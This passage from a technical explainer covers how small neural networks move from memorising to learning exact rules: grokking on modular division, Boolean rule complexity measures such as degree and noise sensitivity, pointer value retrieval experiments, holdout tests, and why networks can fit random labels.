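# When neural networks learn a rule: training set size, rule complexity and sudden jumps in test accuracy

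## Rules, examples and memorising

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function gives the right answers on a set of examples. If all the examples follow an exact rule, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by a fixed number, the trained network may compute the rule and so answer new questions correctly too. Or it may only reproduce the training answers and do no better than guessing on everything else. Accuracy on new questions often jumps suddenly from the level of guessing to near-perfect. Most of what researchers know about this jump comes from small networks trained from scratch on small mathematical puzzles.

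### Half a table of divisions

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a network on division modulo 97. This arithmetic uses only the numbers 0 to 96, and a divided by b is the number c for which b × c leaves remainder a when divided by 97. So 5 divided by 3 is 34, because 3 × 34 = 102, which is 97 + 5. With 97 choices for a and 96 for b (zero is not allowed), the full table has 9,312 entries. The network trained on a random half of them. Each number was entered as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that the symbols were numbers or that 34 follows 33. As in a Sudoku, the empty cells had to be worked out from the filled ones.

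Within 1,000 training steps, the network answered nearly every equation in the half of the table it was trained on correctly. On the other half, it did little or no better than guessing until about 100,000 steps. Its accuracy there then began to climb, and was nearly perfect close to a million steps. The data had not changed in the meantime, and accuracy on the training half had no room left to improve. An explanation has to cover how a network can answer nearly all of 4,656 equations correctly while doing little or no better than guessing on the other 4,656, and what changes when its accuracy on those starts to rise.

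The network was a small transformer, the type of network used in large language models, with about 400,000 weights. Given a pair of symbols, it scores each possible answer, and the one with the highest score counts as its answer. In each training step, the computer runs a batch of examples through the network, calculates a loss (a number that is large when the right answers get low scores) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Power and colleagues used batches of 512 in most of their runs, so nine steps were enough to go through half the division table roughly once.

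The training set is the set of examples used in these steps, and the test set consists of examples that never influence the weights. Here the equations were split between the two sets at random, so both sets came from the same distribution and the test set held no unfamiliar kind of equation. Chance level is the accuracy of guessing. It is about 1% for the division table, where all 97 answers occur equally often, and 50% for a yes-or-no rule whose two answers are equally common.

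A network overfits when its accuracy is high on the training set and much lower on the test set. Memorising is a way of fitting the training examples that does not give the right answers on new inputs. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) isolated memorising by replacing the answers with random ones. This left no rule to find, so a network that reached 99% training accuracy could only have stored the answers. By their accounting, random answers for half of the modulo-97 table take about 31,000 bits to store, and their transformers could store about 0.785 bits per weight, so about 39,000 weights would be enough. The network in the opening example had ten times as many weights, so it clearly had room to memorise, although its design differed somewhat from theirs.

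Weight decay is a penalty that pulls all weights a little towards zero at each step, so a network keeps large weights only where they lower the loss enough to outweigh the penalty. In one set of experiments by Power and colleagues, the network needed less than half as many examples with weight decay as with most other changes to the training procedure. But the million-step run on division used no weight decay, so a late jump can happen without it.

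### Why exact rules

In an algorithmic task, an exact rule determines every correct answer, without noise. The best possible accuracy is therefore 100%, and every wrong answer is the network's error. If the rule is as small as division modulo 97, the experimenter can also test the network on every equation it did not train on. Errors are harder to interpret on labelled photographs, because some labels are wrong and some pictures are ambiguous. When a classifier's answers differ from 3% of the labels, it may be hard to tell whether the classifier or the labels are wrong.

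Ito, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization*, add two further advantages: a program can generate unlimited examples, and the difficulty of the problem can be measured. They contrast this with large language models, whose training text is so vast that a correct answer may come from reasoning or from something very similar in the text. There is no such uncertainty with a network that starts from random weights and sees only 4,656 known equations. But such a network lacks the extensive prior knowledge of the language models used in practice, so a number measured on one may not hold for the other.

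### Examples, training time and model size

Test accuracy can jump as any of three quantities grows, and accounts of "sudden" learning do not always make clear which one they mean.

In the division example, the network and training set stay fixed, and test accuracy jumps partway through a single training run. The jump is called grokking when it happens long after training accuracy has reached about 100%.

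Test accuracy can also jump as the number of training examples increases, which looks similar on a graph to a jump during training. To plot this curve, the experimenter trains a fresh network at each training set size, stops each one after the same number of steps, and records its final test accuracy. Each point therefore belongs to a different network, and none of them need have learned abruptly. The data threshold is the training set size around which the curve rises steeply from near chance. Well above it, the late jump during training tends to disappear. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) used addition modulo 97, which has 9,409 pairs, and trained on only 1,882 of them because networks trained on larger fractions generalise without the characteristic delay.

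Song and Ye varied the width of the network while keeping the training set at half of a modular division table. The smallest networks failed on both training and test equations. Somewhat larger ones learned both together, with no delay. In most of their sweeps, only the larger networks memorised first and generalised later. Several of the networks that generalised without delay had more than enough capacity to store the whole training set, so capacity alone does not make a network memorise. Song and Ye's explanation is that both memorising and finding the rule take fewer passes through the data in a bigger network, but the time needed for memorising falls faster, so beyond a certain size memorising happens first.

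A network given less data needs longer training to learn the rule, so a data threshold means little without the training budget. Power and colleagues measured this effect for a different table, the composition of rearrangements of five objects. When the training set held 25 to 30% of the table, removing one more percentage point raised the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40 to 50%. If that rate held over a wider range, training ten times longer would lower the threshold by about six percentage points.

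In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) made the broadest attempt to separate the effects, testing 384 combinations of task, width, training fraction, learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) and weight decay. The networks were simpler than transformers and were trained on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. Among the runs that reached 95% test accuracy, doubling the training fraction cut the number of steps needed about fourfold, while doubling the width cut it by a factor of only 1.2. It seems believable that data matters more than width for these tasks, though Kataria tested only three widths. The exact exponent in Kataria's formula is less certain. It implies that going from 30% to 29% of the table should lengthen training by about 7%, far less than the 40 to 50% that Power and colleagues found near the smallest training fractions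 that worked. The two studies used different tasks and networks, but a single curve fitted to fractions from 30% to 97% probably also smooths over the steep part near the threshold.

Kataria also found that nearly all runs with strong weight decay generalised, compared with fewer than 60% of runs with the weakest setting. Kataria conjectured that the memorising solution is stable when weight decay is below a critical strength. But each run ended at 150,000 steps. The division run without weight decay had barely begun to generalise by that point, so some of the failed runs may only have needed more time.

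Double descent, in which test error falls, rises to a peak and falls again, can also appear along any of these three quantities.

### Measuring the complexity of a rule

Some rules need far more examples than others, and it would help to know which in advance. The cleanest measures of difficulty apply to Boolean functions, which take a string of bits and return one of two answers. The standard example of a hard Boolean function is parity, which returns whether the number of ones among certain chosen bits is odd or even. Parity is addition modulo 2, so it belongs to the same family as the modular tasks above.

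The simplest measure of a rule's complexity is the number of input positions that together determine the output. For the parity of 3 bits in a 30-bit input, that number is 3, and adding more irrelevant bits would not change it.

Degree refines the count. Write each bit as +1 for a zero and −1 for a one. As O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, explain, every Boolean function then equals exactly one polynomial in which no variable appears squared, since the square of ±1 is always 1. The degree is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term. A parity of k bits is the single term x₁x₂…x_k, of degree k, because each −1 in the product flips the sign. The majority vote of three bits is

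½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The three-bit majority also has degree 3, but simpler terms make up most of it. The squares of a Boolean function's coefficients always add up to 1, so each square measures its term's share of the function. The single-bit terms together make up three quarters of the majority, and the product of all three bits makes up the other quarter. The three-bit parity consists entirely of that product.

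Degree affects learning because low-degree terms are easy to detect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes a learner that measures how strongly the answer correlates with the parity of each small group of bits, then adds up the results. Among 30 bits there are 4,060 groups of three and about 30 million groups of ten. Over uniformly random inputs, a parity of ten bits also has zero correlation with the parity of any other group, so finding nine of the ten correct bits gives no hint that the search is close. Neural networks do not run this procedure, so the counts do not predict how many examples a network will need, but they show where the difficulty lies.

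Noise sensitivity measures the same thing without using polynomials. It is the probability that the rule's answer changes when each bit of a random input is flipped independently with a small probability d.

For a parity of k bits the answer changes exactly when an odd number of those bits flip. To find that probability, write −1 for each bit that flips and +1 for each that does not. Each of these numbers averages (1 − d) − d = 1 − 2d. The flips are independent, so the product of all k numbers averages (1 − 2d)^k. The product is −1 if an odd number of bits flipped, which happens with some probability q, and +1 otherwise, so its average must also be 1 − 2q. Setting the two averages equal gives

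q = (1 − (1 − 2d)^k) / 2.

With d = 0.1 this is 0.10 for a single bit, 0.24 for three bits and 0.45 for ten. In the ten-bit case only one bit flips on average, but the answer changes almost half the time. The correct answer to a very similar input is then almost no guide, which is a problem for any learner that relies on resemblance to its training examples.

Majority vote behaves quite differently from parity. Zhao derives the general formula for noise sensitivity, (1 − S)/2, where S is the sum over all terms of each term's share times (1 − 2d) raised to the number of bits in that term. For the three-bit majority at d = 0.1, S is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.512 = 0.728, and the noise sensitivity is 0.14. It rises as more bits vote, but O'Donnell and Tan prove that it approaches a limit of arccos(1 − 2d)/π, which is 0.20 at d = 0.1. This limit exists because the typical winning margin and the typical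 change caused by the flips both grow with the square root of the number of bits, so their ratio stays roughly constant. Parity has no such margin, so flipping any single bit changes its output.

The formula also links the two measures. High powers of (1 − 2d) are close to zero, so a rule with much of its share in large terms cannot be stable. Zhao shows that the share in terms with 1/d or more bits is at most about 2.3 times the noise sensitivity. A rule whose output rarely changes under noise is therefore mostly low-degree, and the group-checking learner can learn it.

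Some evidence suggests that rules with higher noise sensitivity are harder for networks to learn. In *Pointer Value Retrieval*, Zhang, Raghu and colleagues (2021) estimated noise sensitivity for several rules that combine a window of digits, with each digit written in bits. As the window widened, noise sensitivity rose steadily for the sum modulo 10, showed no consistent trend for majority vote, and fell for the minimum and maximum. The fall is expected, since the largest of many digits is usually a 9. When they trained networks on these rules, only the modular sum became noticeably harder to learn with wider windows.

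### Where the measures disagree

None of these measures ranks all rules correctly. Consider the AND of ten bits, which is true only if all ten are ones. It depends on ten positions and has degree 10, exactly like the ten-bit parity, yet *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026) notes that AND is much the easier of the two to compute. Noise sensitivity does separate them:

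| Rule | Positions that matter | Degree | Noise sensitivity at d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Majority of 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.14 |
| Parity of 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.24 |
| AND of 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.001 |
| Parity of 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.45 |

The tiny value for AND is a little misleading, though. The rule is true for only one input in 1,024, so a network that always outputs "false" reaches 99.9% accuracy without having learned anything about the rule.

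Average sensitivity, a measure closely related to noise sensitivity, is the number of single-bit flips that would change the answer, averaged over all inputs. (For very small d, noise sensitivity is roughly d times this number.) Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, give its value for inputs of n bits as n for the parity of the whole string, about the square root of n for majority, and 1 for the rule that returns the first bit. They prove that when transformers compute highly sensitive rules on long inputs, tiny changes to the weights alter their answers substantially, and they argue that this is why training rarely finds such solutions.

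A rule's average sensitivity does not determine whether a transformer can learn it either. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, look at how sensitivity is spread across inputs. They prove that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random starting weights almost surely has many inputs on which few single-bit flips change the output. Majority has many inputs where no single flip changes the answer, and transformers learn it reliably. The first-bit rule has none, since flipping the first bit always changes the answer. For this reason Kövér and colleagues class it as unlearnable for long inputs, despite its low average sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin, citing earlier experiments, report that transformers learn this rule well. Both claims can be true if the theorem applies only to inputs longer than those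 in the experiments, but it would be unwise to use the theorem to predict what a network will do with 30 bits.

How hard a rule is to learn also depends on how its terms fit together. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) summarises earlier results on the "staircase" property, which a rule has when its larger terms build on smaller ones. A network can learn a function containing x₁, x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₃ one bit at a time. The term x₁x₂x₃ alone has the same degree, but there is no smaller term to learn first. Two-layer networks can need vastly more training on functions that lack the property. Other measures of complexity count the operations needed to work out the answer, or how many of them must happen one after another.

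In modular arithmetic on abstract symbols, rules that depend on the same number of positions can differ in how hard they are to learn. Every rule that Power and colleagues tested on pairs of numbers depends on exactly two positions. Their networks learned addition and division modulo 97 from part of the table, but for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 they only memorised the training examples within the training budget, even with 95% of the table to train on. Rules that look different can also be equally hard. Multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 97 and adding numbers modulo 96 produce the same table once the symbols are renamed, so they are the same task for a network given only the symbols.

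## Pointer value retrieval: test accuracy as data and rule complexity grow

A table such as division modulo 97 has a fixed size and difficulty. Testing how the data threshold changes with rule complexity requires a family of rules that differ in complexity and little else. Zhang and colleagues introduced such a family, called pointer value retrieval, in a 2021 study that they revised in 2022. One part of each input, the pointer, gives the position of another part, and the answer depends on that other part. They trained networks on versions of increasing complexity, with training sets ranging from about a hundred examples to 50 million.

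### One input, worked by hand

One example of an input in pointer value retrieval is the eleven digits 3 7 0 4 9 2 8 1 5 6 2. The first digit, 3, is the pointer. The other ten digits occupy positions 0 to 9, so position 0 holds a 7 and position 3 holds a 9. In the simplest version of the task, the answer is the digit at the pointer's position, which here is 9.

In harder versions, the answer also depends on the next m digits, called neighbours. The network has to add the m + 1 digits in this window and give the last digit of their sum. With m = 1, the sum is 9 + 2 = 11 and the answer is 1. With m = 2, the sum is 9 + 2 + 8 = 19 and the answer is 9. With m = 3, the sum is 9 + 2 + 8 + 1 = 20 and the answer is 0. If the pointer were 4 instead of 3, the sum for m = 3 would be 2 + 8 + 1 + 5 = 16 and the answer would be 6.

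With m = 3, only four of the ten digits after the pointer affect the answer, and the pointer determines which four. This makes the task harder than adding four digits in fixed places. When Zhang and colleagues set the pointer to 0 in every example, so the window never moved, the networks could learn from several orders of magnitude fewer examples.

A window that starts near the end extends past the last digit. In *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022) mention wrapping around to the beginning as one solution, but in their experiments they mostly cut the window short. The choice affects some of the counts below.

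As with the modular tables, the network receives each digit as an arbitrary symbol. There are ten possible answers, so chance accuracy is 10%. Even a million training examples cover only one in 100,000 of the 10¹¹ possible inputs. If a network stores whole inputs, almost no test input will match one it has stored.

### Why a sum modulo 10

Zhang and colleagues also considered the window's median, most common digit, minimum and maximum. They chose the modular sum for most experiments because its noise sensitivity rises steadily as the window widens.

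In the window 9, 2, 8, 1, changing any one digit changes the last digit of the sum, but the maximum stays 9 whatever happens to the 2, the 8 and the 1. The maximum also allows shortcuts. Among windows of four random digits, 34% contain a 9, so a network that always answers 9 scores well above chance. A network that has found only three of the four relevant digits gets the maximum right about 80% of the time. On the modular sum, the same network does no better than guessing, because the missing digit is equally likely to shift the answer by any amount from 0 to 9, so partial progress in locating the window does not raise test accuracy.

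Zhang and colleagues conjectured that noise sensitivity predicts how hard a task is to learn, and Abbe and colleagues later proved a result in that direction for yes-or-no rules. As before, let S be 1 minus twice the noise sensitivity. They add as many irrelevant bits to the input as the rule has relevant ones, and consider a fully connected network with E connections after t training steps. Its error is then at least

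½ − C · t · √E · S^(1/4),

where ½ is the error of a network that has learned nothing and C depends on the learning rate and on the size and noise of the training signal. For a parity of k bits, S is (1 − 2d)^k, and the theorem allows any flip probability d below ¼. With d close to that limit, every four bits added to the parity halve the last term, so the network needs at least twice as many steps before its error can fall by a given amount. The theorem limits training steps and network size rather than the number of examples, and it assumes noisy training steps with large batches. It supports the idea that noise-sensitive rules are hard, but it cannot locate a data threshold.

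### Test accuracy against training set size

In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. They varied m from 0 to 3 and the training set size from about 100 to 1,000,000 examples. Training accuracy was 100% for every combination of m and set size. For m up to 2, test accuracy was at chance on the smallest sets and jumped to 100% as the sets grew, with larger m needing more data. For m = 3, it was still at chance with a million examples.

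So the MLP fit a million training examples without learning anything that helped it on new ones. Storing a million digits takes about 3.3 million bits, or about 2.3 bits for each of the MLP's 1.4 million weights. That is roughly three times what Song and Ye measured in their transformers.

Larger training sets also meant more training steps in this experiment, because each network made 200 passes through its set in batches of 1,024. Networks took about 2,000 steps with 10,000 examples and about 195,000 with a million, and those with the smallest sets took at least 800. As with the modular tables, much longer training might have lowered the thresholds. It probably wouldn't have changed the order of the tasks, since networks trained on the same number of examples took the same number of steps whatever the value of m.

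### Different networks

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other networks: an MLP with layers twice as wide, a transformer and an MLP-Mixer. A transformer combines information from different positions through attention, in which the input determines how much weight each position gets. The Mixer has a similar layout but replaces attention with fully connected layers, whose weights are the same for every input after training.

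The wider MLP had 5.1 million weights, three and a half times as many as the original, and performed about the same. The transformer and the Mixer, with about 8.4 and 8.5 million weights, solved the more complex versions with much less data, and the Mixer did best. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to design rather than size. The similar results of the two MLPs support this explanation, although no MLP in the comparison was as large as the transformer or the Mixer.

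Theory gives a reason for part of this gap. Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?*, analyse tasks in which each output depends on a few relevant symbols and the input describes where those symbols are, much as a pointer does. They prove that a one-layer transformer can learn such a task if and only if it has at least as many attention heads (separate attention mechanisms) as there are relevant symbols. The number of examples it then needs hardly depends on the input's length. On a simplified version of the task, feedforward networks, which include MLPs, need a number of examples that grows in proportion to that length. The difference may be modest with eleven digits, and the theorem does not explain the Mixer's lead over the transformer.

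The Mixer's lead over the transformer reappeared in a newer experiment. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave networks 16 random bits and had them predict 16 more, each the parity of three of the original bits. The three positions differed between output bits but stayed fixed throughout training. A Mixer learned the right positions about ten times as efficiently as a transformer. This advantage appeared on only one of their two tasks, and that task has no pointer, so it is only a partial parallel to pointer value retrieval.

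The work of Baherwani and colleagues suggests that finding the right bits is the slow part of training, and that computing their parity is easy after that. The transformer's loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped sharply each time the network found the three positions for one more output bit. When the researchers biased its attention towards the correct positions from the start, it learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once. This fits the finding that pointer value retrieval needs far fewer examples when the window stays in one place.

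### Up to 50 million examples

Zhang and colleagues then extended the training sets to 50 million examples for the MLP and the Mixer. With about ten million examples, the MLP learned the m = 3 task, on which it had been at chance. On still larger sets, it no longer reached 100% training accuracy. This is unsurprising because storing ten million answers would take 23 bits per weight. At that size, the MLP could presumably fit the training set only by finding the rule, so its training accuracy had to fall where it did not.

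The Mixer kept improving as the training sets grew, and it solved increasingly complex versions of the task. On the hardest versions, some runs failed to learn even the training set, and Zhang and colleagues left out runs whose training accuracy was below 20%.

According to a formula in the study, the Mixer reaches 100% test accuracy on the task with m neighbours at about 5 × 10^(m+3) examples, so each extra digit in the window would require ten times as much data. But the formula does not agree with other runs in the same study.

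| m | Digits added | Combinations of pointer and window | Examples by the formula | Other runs in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 5,000 | |
| 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 50,000 | |
| 2 | 3 | 10,000 | 500,000 | Some MLPs generalise with 300,000 |
| 3 | 4 | 100,000 | 5 million | MLP at chance with 1 million, learns with 10 million |
| 4 | 5 | 1 million | 50 million | |
| 5 | 6 | 10 million | 500 million | Some Mixers generalise with 5 million |

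At m = 5 the formula gives 500 million examples, ten times the largest training set in the study. But Zhang and colleagues show Mixers that generalise well at m = 5 after training on 5 million, a hundredth as many. If "5 neighbors" in the description of those runs meant five digits in total, so that m was 4, the formula would still give ten times as many examples as those Mixers were trained on. At m = 2 some MLPs succeed with fewer examples than the formula gives for the Mixer, even though the Mixer is supposed to need less data.

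The formula may describe the training set size at which the Mixer succeeds reliably, while some of the runs at 5 million examples may have succeeded by luck. Other runs with the same settings failed, which is consistent with this explanation. The formula may also have an error in its exponent. The general finding that wider windows need much more data is safer to rely on than the exact factor of ten.

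### Could the network be using a lookup table?

A correct answer does not show how a network reached it. *Pointer value retrieval* has also been used to test language models, and *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) includes an example in which GPT-3.5-Turbo, now long superseded, gave the right answer with an invalid explanation. The small networks give no explanations, so researchers have to investigate how they reach their answers by choosing which examples to train and test them on.

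A network that learns to find the window but never learns to add could still answer correctly by storing a table with one answer for each combination of a pointer and the m + 1 digits in its window. There are ten pointers and 10^(m+1) possible digit sequences, so the table has 10^(m+2) entries. Test accuracy would rise once the training set had filled most of them. Zhang and colleagues raise this possibility.

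If the Mixer needs 5 × 10^(m+3) examples, the formula is consistent with such a table, because each of the 10^(m+2) combinations has then appeared about 50 times on average and practically no entry is missing.

The Mixers trained on 5 million examples at m = 5 are more informative. Their table has 10 million entries, so each entry appears 0.5 times on average in the training data. With random sampling, a share of 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%, of the entries appear at least once. A network that looked up those answers and guessed the rest would be right about 45% of the time, so lookup alone is unlikely to explain good generalisation.

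This argument depends on how the task treats windows near the end. If they are cut short, half of the pointers lead to windows of five digits or fewer, and the training set covers nearly all of those, so a table would cover about 70% of test inputs. The argument also depends on m being 5, a number taken from a single figure caption. If the window had five digits instead of six, the table would have only a million entries, and 5 million examples would fill more than 99% of them. The task description suggests six, because zero neighbours means one digit.

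The failures are firmer evidence that a full table does not produce the jump. At m = 3 there are 100,000 combinations, so a million examples show each one ten times on average and miss fewer than one in 10,000. The MLP's test accuracy was still at chance. The data contained nearly all the entries, but the network could not use them because it had not learned which digits to use. For this network, the data threshold was well above the amount of data needed to fill the table.

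### Leaving combinations out of training

A more direct check is a holdout shift, which tests the network only on combinations that the experimenter deliberately left out of training. A network that has learned the rule should still answer correctly, while a lookup table has no entries for these combinations.

Zhang and colleagues first tried this with pictures. Each input was a two-by-two grid of handwritten digits, with the pointer at the top left. A pointer from 0 to 3 made the top right digit the answer, 4 to 6 the bottom left, and 7 to 9 the bottom right. Two standard image networks, VGG and ResNet, learned this very well when the training set contained every digit in every position. In the holdout version, the training set never had 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, 4, 5 or 6 at the bottom left, or 7, 8, 9 or 0 at the bottom right. Every digit still appeared elsewhere in the grid, and all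 ten pointers occurred. On test grids made of the missing combinations, accuracy started at chance and fell to 0% as training went on.

Accuracy below chance means that the network has learned something that is wrong for the test. Here it learned a pattern that was true in the training data. A pointer from 0 to 3 never went with the answers 1, 2 or 3, because those digits were never in the selected place. Each training step raises the score of the right answer and lowers the others, so for these pointers the scores of 1, 2 and 3 only went down. In the holdout test, the right answer was always one of those three. The scores that Zhang and colleagues inspected show this effect. Networks trained on the restricted grids gave the missing answers very low scores, while networks trained on all grids did not.

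Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks had done well on the ordinary test by something like matching to similar examples, without learning the pointer rule. That goes slightly beyond the evidence. The networks that failed had trained on different data from those that succeeded, and their training data fitted "follow the pointer" and "follow the pointer, but never answer 1, 2 or 3 when it points to the top right" equally well. The experiment shows that training does not favour the more general rule.

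Abbe and colleagues found a similar effect with bits and could predict its size. In their smallest example, all bits are written as +1 or −1, and x₁ is a pointer. If x₁ is +1, the answer is x₂x₃, and if x₁ is −1, the answer is x₃x₄. If x₂ is always +1 during training, x₂x₃ always equals x₃, so the training data fit both terms equally well. A network that learns the simpler term, x₃, will be wrong on every input where x₁ is +1 and x₂ is −1. These are a quarter of all inputs, and guessing would get 50% of them right.

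In general, a network that prefers simpler terms in this way should have an error equal to the influence of the fixed bit, which is the probability that flipping the bit changes the correct answer. The error here is half the average squared difference between output and answer. It equals ½ in the example above. Abbe and colleagues tested this prediction on a task with three pointer bits, eight further bits and a majority vote over three-bit windows. They fixed each of the eight bits in turn and averaged over 40 runs. The errors of the MLP and the transformer closely matched the influence. The Mixer's errors followed the same pattern but were higher, even though it had needed the least data on ordinary tests.

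Networks did much better when Zhang and colleagues left out combinations of digits instead of single digits in particular positions. They returned to sequences with m = 1 and m = 2 and removed every training example whose window contained the digits 0, 1 (or 0, 1, 2) in that order. In harder variants they also removed other orderings, up to all six for three digits. They then tested the networks only on the missing windows, with random pointers and random digits elsewhere. In training, each digit still appeared in every position and every pointer appeared with every answer, so the pattern that misled the image networks was absent. When training succeeded, the networks scored 100% on the missing windows, even with all orderings removed.

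A table with blanks could not do that, so these networks had learned something more general about the sum, though it is less clear how general. The digits 0, 1 and 2 add up to 3 in any order, so every question in the three-digit test had the same correct answer. The score is still meaningful because nothing in training favoured that answer, which was slightly rarer than the others. But the test covers only one sum and six of the thousand possible windows.

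Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) ran a much broader test on a closely related task in *Assign and Add*. Their two-layer transformer read assignments such as c = 1, b = 17, a = 42 and had to work out b + 19 modulo 59, which is 36. As with a pointer, the network must look up a value before it can add. They removed about 30% of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers from training, whether the numbers appeared directly or through letters. The network got 99.4% of the missing pairs right. In separate runs that varied the share of pairs in training, it needed about a quarter of them to generalise to the rest.

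Exoo and colleagues also looked inside one trained network and identified how it worked. Attention finds the two numbers, following any letters to their values, and the last layer adds them. The addition step is the same whether the numbers come directly or through letters, and when run on its own, it was right on 99.94% of all pairs. The network learned to add before it learned to look up letters, which was possible because some of its training examples contained only plain numbers. Pointer value retrieval has no such examples, so the network has to learn to find the window and compute the sum from the same data, which may be partly why it needs so much data.

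### Fast and slow learners

The perfect score on missing digit windows excludes failed runs. Training on three-digit windows was often unstable, and Zhang and colleagues discarded runs with a training accuracy below 60%. This is reasonable because a network that has not learned its training set cannot show much about generalisation. But they also describe setting aside "slow learners", some of which fit their training sets perfectly. If those runs were also excluded, the result shows that a network can generalise to missing windows, but provides little evidence of how often it will.

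Some networks also learned slowly in the ordinary tests. With 300,000 examples at m = 2, some MLPs reached 100% training accuracy quickly and generalised well, while others with the same architecture and amount of data took longer and generalised poorly. The Mixers trained on 5 million examples at m = 5 showed the same split. Each of the 10,000 combinations in the MLP task had appeared about 30 times, so missing table entries cannot explain the MLPs' failures either.

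To find out whether the two groups had learned different things, Zhang and colleagues compared their internal activity using centered kernel alignment. This measure compares which inputs two networks represent as similar, and a score of 1 means that the patterns of similarity match. In an experiment that left out all six orderings of a three-digit window, two fast learners scored 0.91 with each other, while a fast and a slow learner scored 0.32. In the ordinary runs, the fast learners were also more similar to each other than to the slow learner, even on the slow learner's own training examples, all of which it answered correctly. These comparisons involve only a handful of networks, but they suggest that the fast learners found similar solutions and the slow learner found a different one.

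Unlike in grokking, the networks that fitted the training set soonest were the ones that generalised. Song and Ye's account of a race between memorising and finding the rule is consistent with both patterns. Half a division table contains only a few thousand answers, so a network can memorise them quickly. Memorising 300,000 answers takes much longer, so a network that finds the rule can fit them all before another has memorised them. Zhang and colleagues did not establish why some runs find the rule and others do not. They also stopped training after a fixed number of passes, so some of the slow learners might have generalised later.

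## Why perfect training accuracy can come with chance test accuracy

On pointer value retrieval with three neighbours, an MLP fitted a million training examples but scored at chance on new inputs. Perfect training accuracy shows only that the network computes one of the many functions that match the training answers, and most of those functions are useless on other inputs.

### Fitting labels that follow no rule

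*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known demonstration, in which every training label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, was replaced with a random one. A network with 1.6 million weights reached 100% training accuracy on both the true and the random labels. Its test accuracy was 86% after training on the true labels and 9.8% after training on the random ones, where guessing gives 10%. Fitting the random labels took longer by only a small factor. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network fitted 95% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

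Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2N + n weights can give any chosen answers to N different examples with n input values each. The construction uses n weights to turn each example into a single number, which puts the examples in order along a line. Each example then gets its own hidden unit, which switches on between the previous example and its own and corrects the output to the required answer. For 10,000 strings of 50 bits, this takes 20,050 weights. Between the training examples, the output depends on their accidental order along the line.

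Networks do learn something from random labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) shows that their weights align with the main directions of variation in the images. This alignment can help later training on other labels, but it cannot help predict a random label.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied Boolean functions of seven bits, which have only 128 possible inputs. If the training set gives the outputs for 64 of them, 2⁶⁴ functions (about 18 billion billion) agree with every training example. On each of the other 64 inputs, half of these functions output 0 and half output 1. A learner that picked one of them at random would have perfect training accuracy and, on average, 50% test accuracy, whatever the rule.

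Neural networks are biased toward simple functions. When Mingard and colleagues gave a network random weights a hundred million times, simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. They measured a function's simplicity by how well its list of 128 outputs compresses. After training on 64 inputs, networks with a strong bias did well on simple rules. Networks with starting weights eight times larger had a weaker bias and did noticeably worse on the same rules. Both kinds of network did poorly on very complex rules.

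### The nearest training example

A nearest-neighbour learner, which is much simpler than a neural network, shows how a reasonable preference for giving similar inputs the same label can lead to chance test accuracy. It stores the training set and gives each new input the label of the training example that differs from it in the fewest bits. Its training accuracy is always 100%, because every training example is its own nearest neighbour.

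Suppose the training set contains 10,000 random strings of 50 bits. Two random strings differ in 25 bits on average, and only about one pair in 6,500 differs in 12 or fewer. The training string nearest to a new input therefore typically differs from it in about 12 bits.

If the rule returns a single input bit, that bit has a 12/50 chance of being one of the 12 that differ, so the neighbour has the right label 76% of the time. For a parity of three bits, the two labels agree when none or exactly two of the three bits differ. Of the 19,600 ways to choose three bits from 50, 8,436 include none of the 12 differing bits and 2,508 include exactly two, so the labels agree 56% of the time. For a parity of ten bits, they agree 50% of the time, to within a hundredth of a percentage point.

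| Training examples | Bits in which the nearest one differs | One bit matters | Parity of 3 | Parity of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 68% | 51% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 12 | 76% | 56% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 9 | 82% | 62% | 50% |

More data helps with the first two rules but has no visible effect on the third. The training set would need about 22 trillion examples for a typical new input to have a neighbour within one bit of it, and that neighbour's label would still be wrong for the new input about 20% of the time.

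So for a sufficiently noise-sensitive rule, an input's similarity to a training example gives practically no information about the input's label. Combining the labels of many neighbours can turn weak evidence into a reliable prediction, and this is feasible for the three-bit parity. For the ten-bit parity, the evidence from each neighbour is so weak that this would take billions of examples.

### The kernel regime

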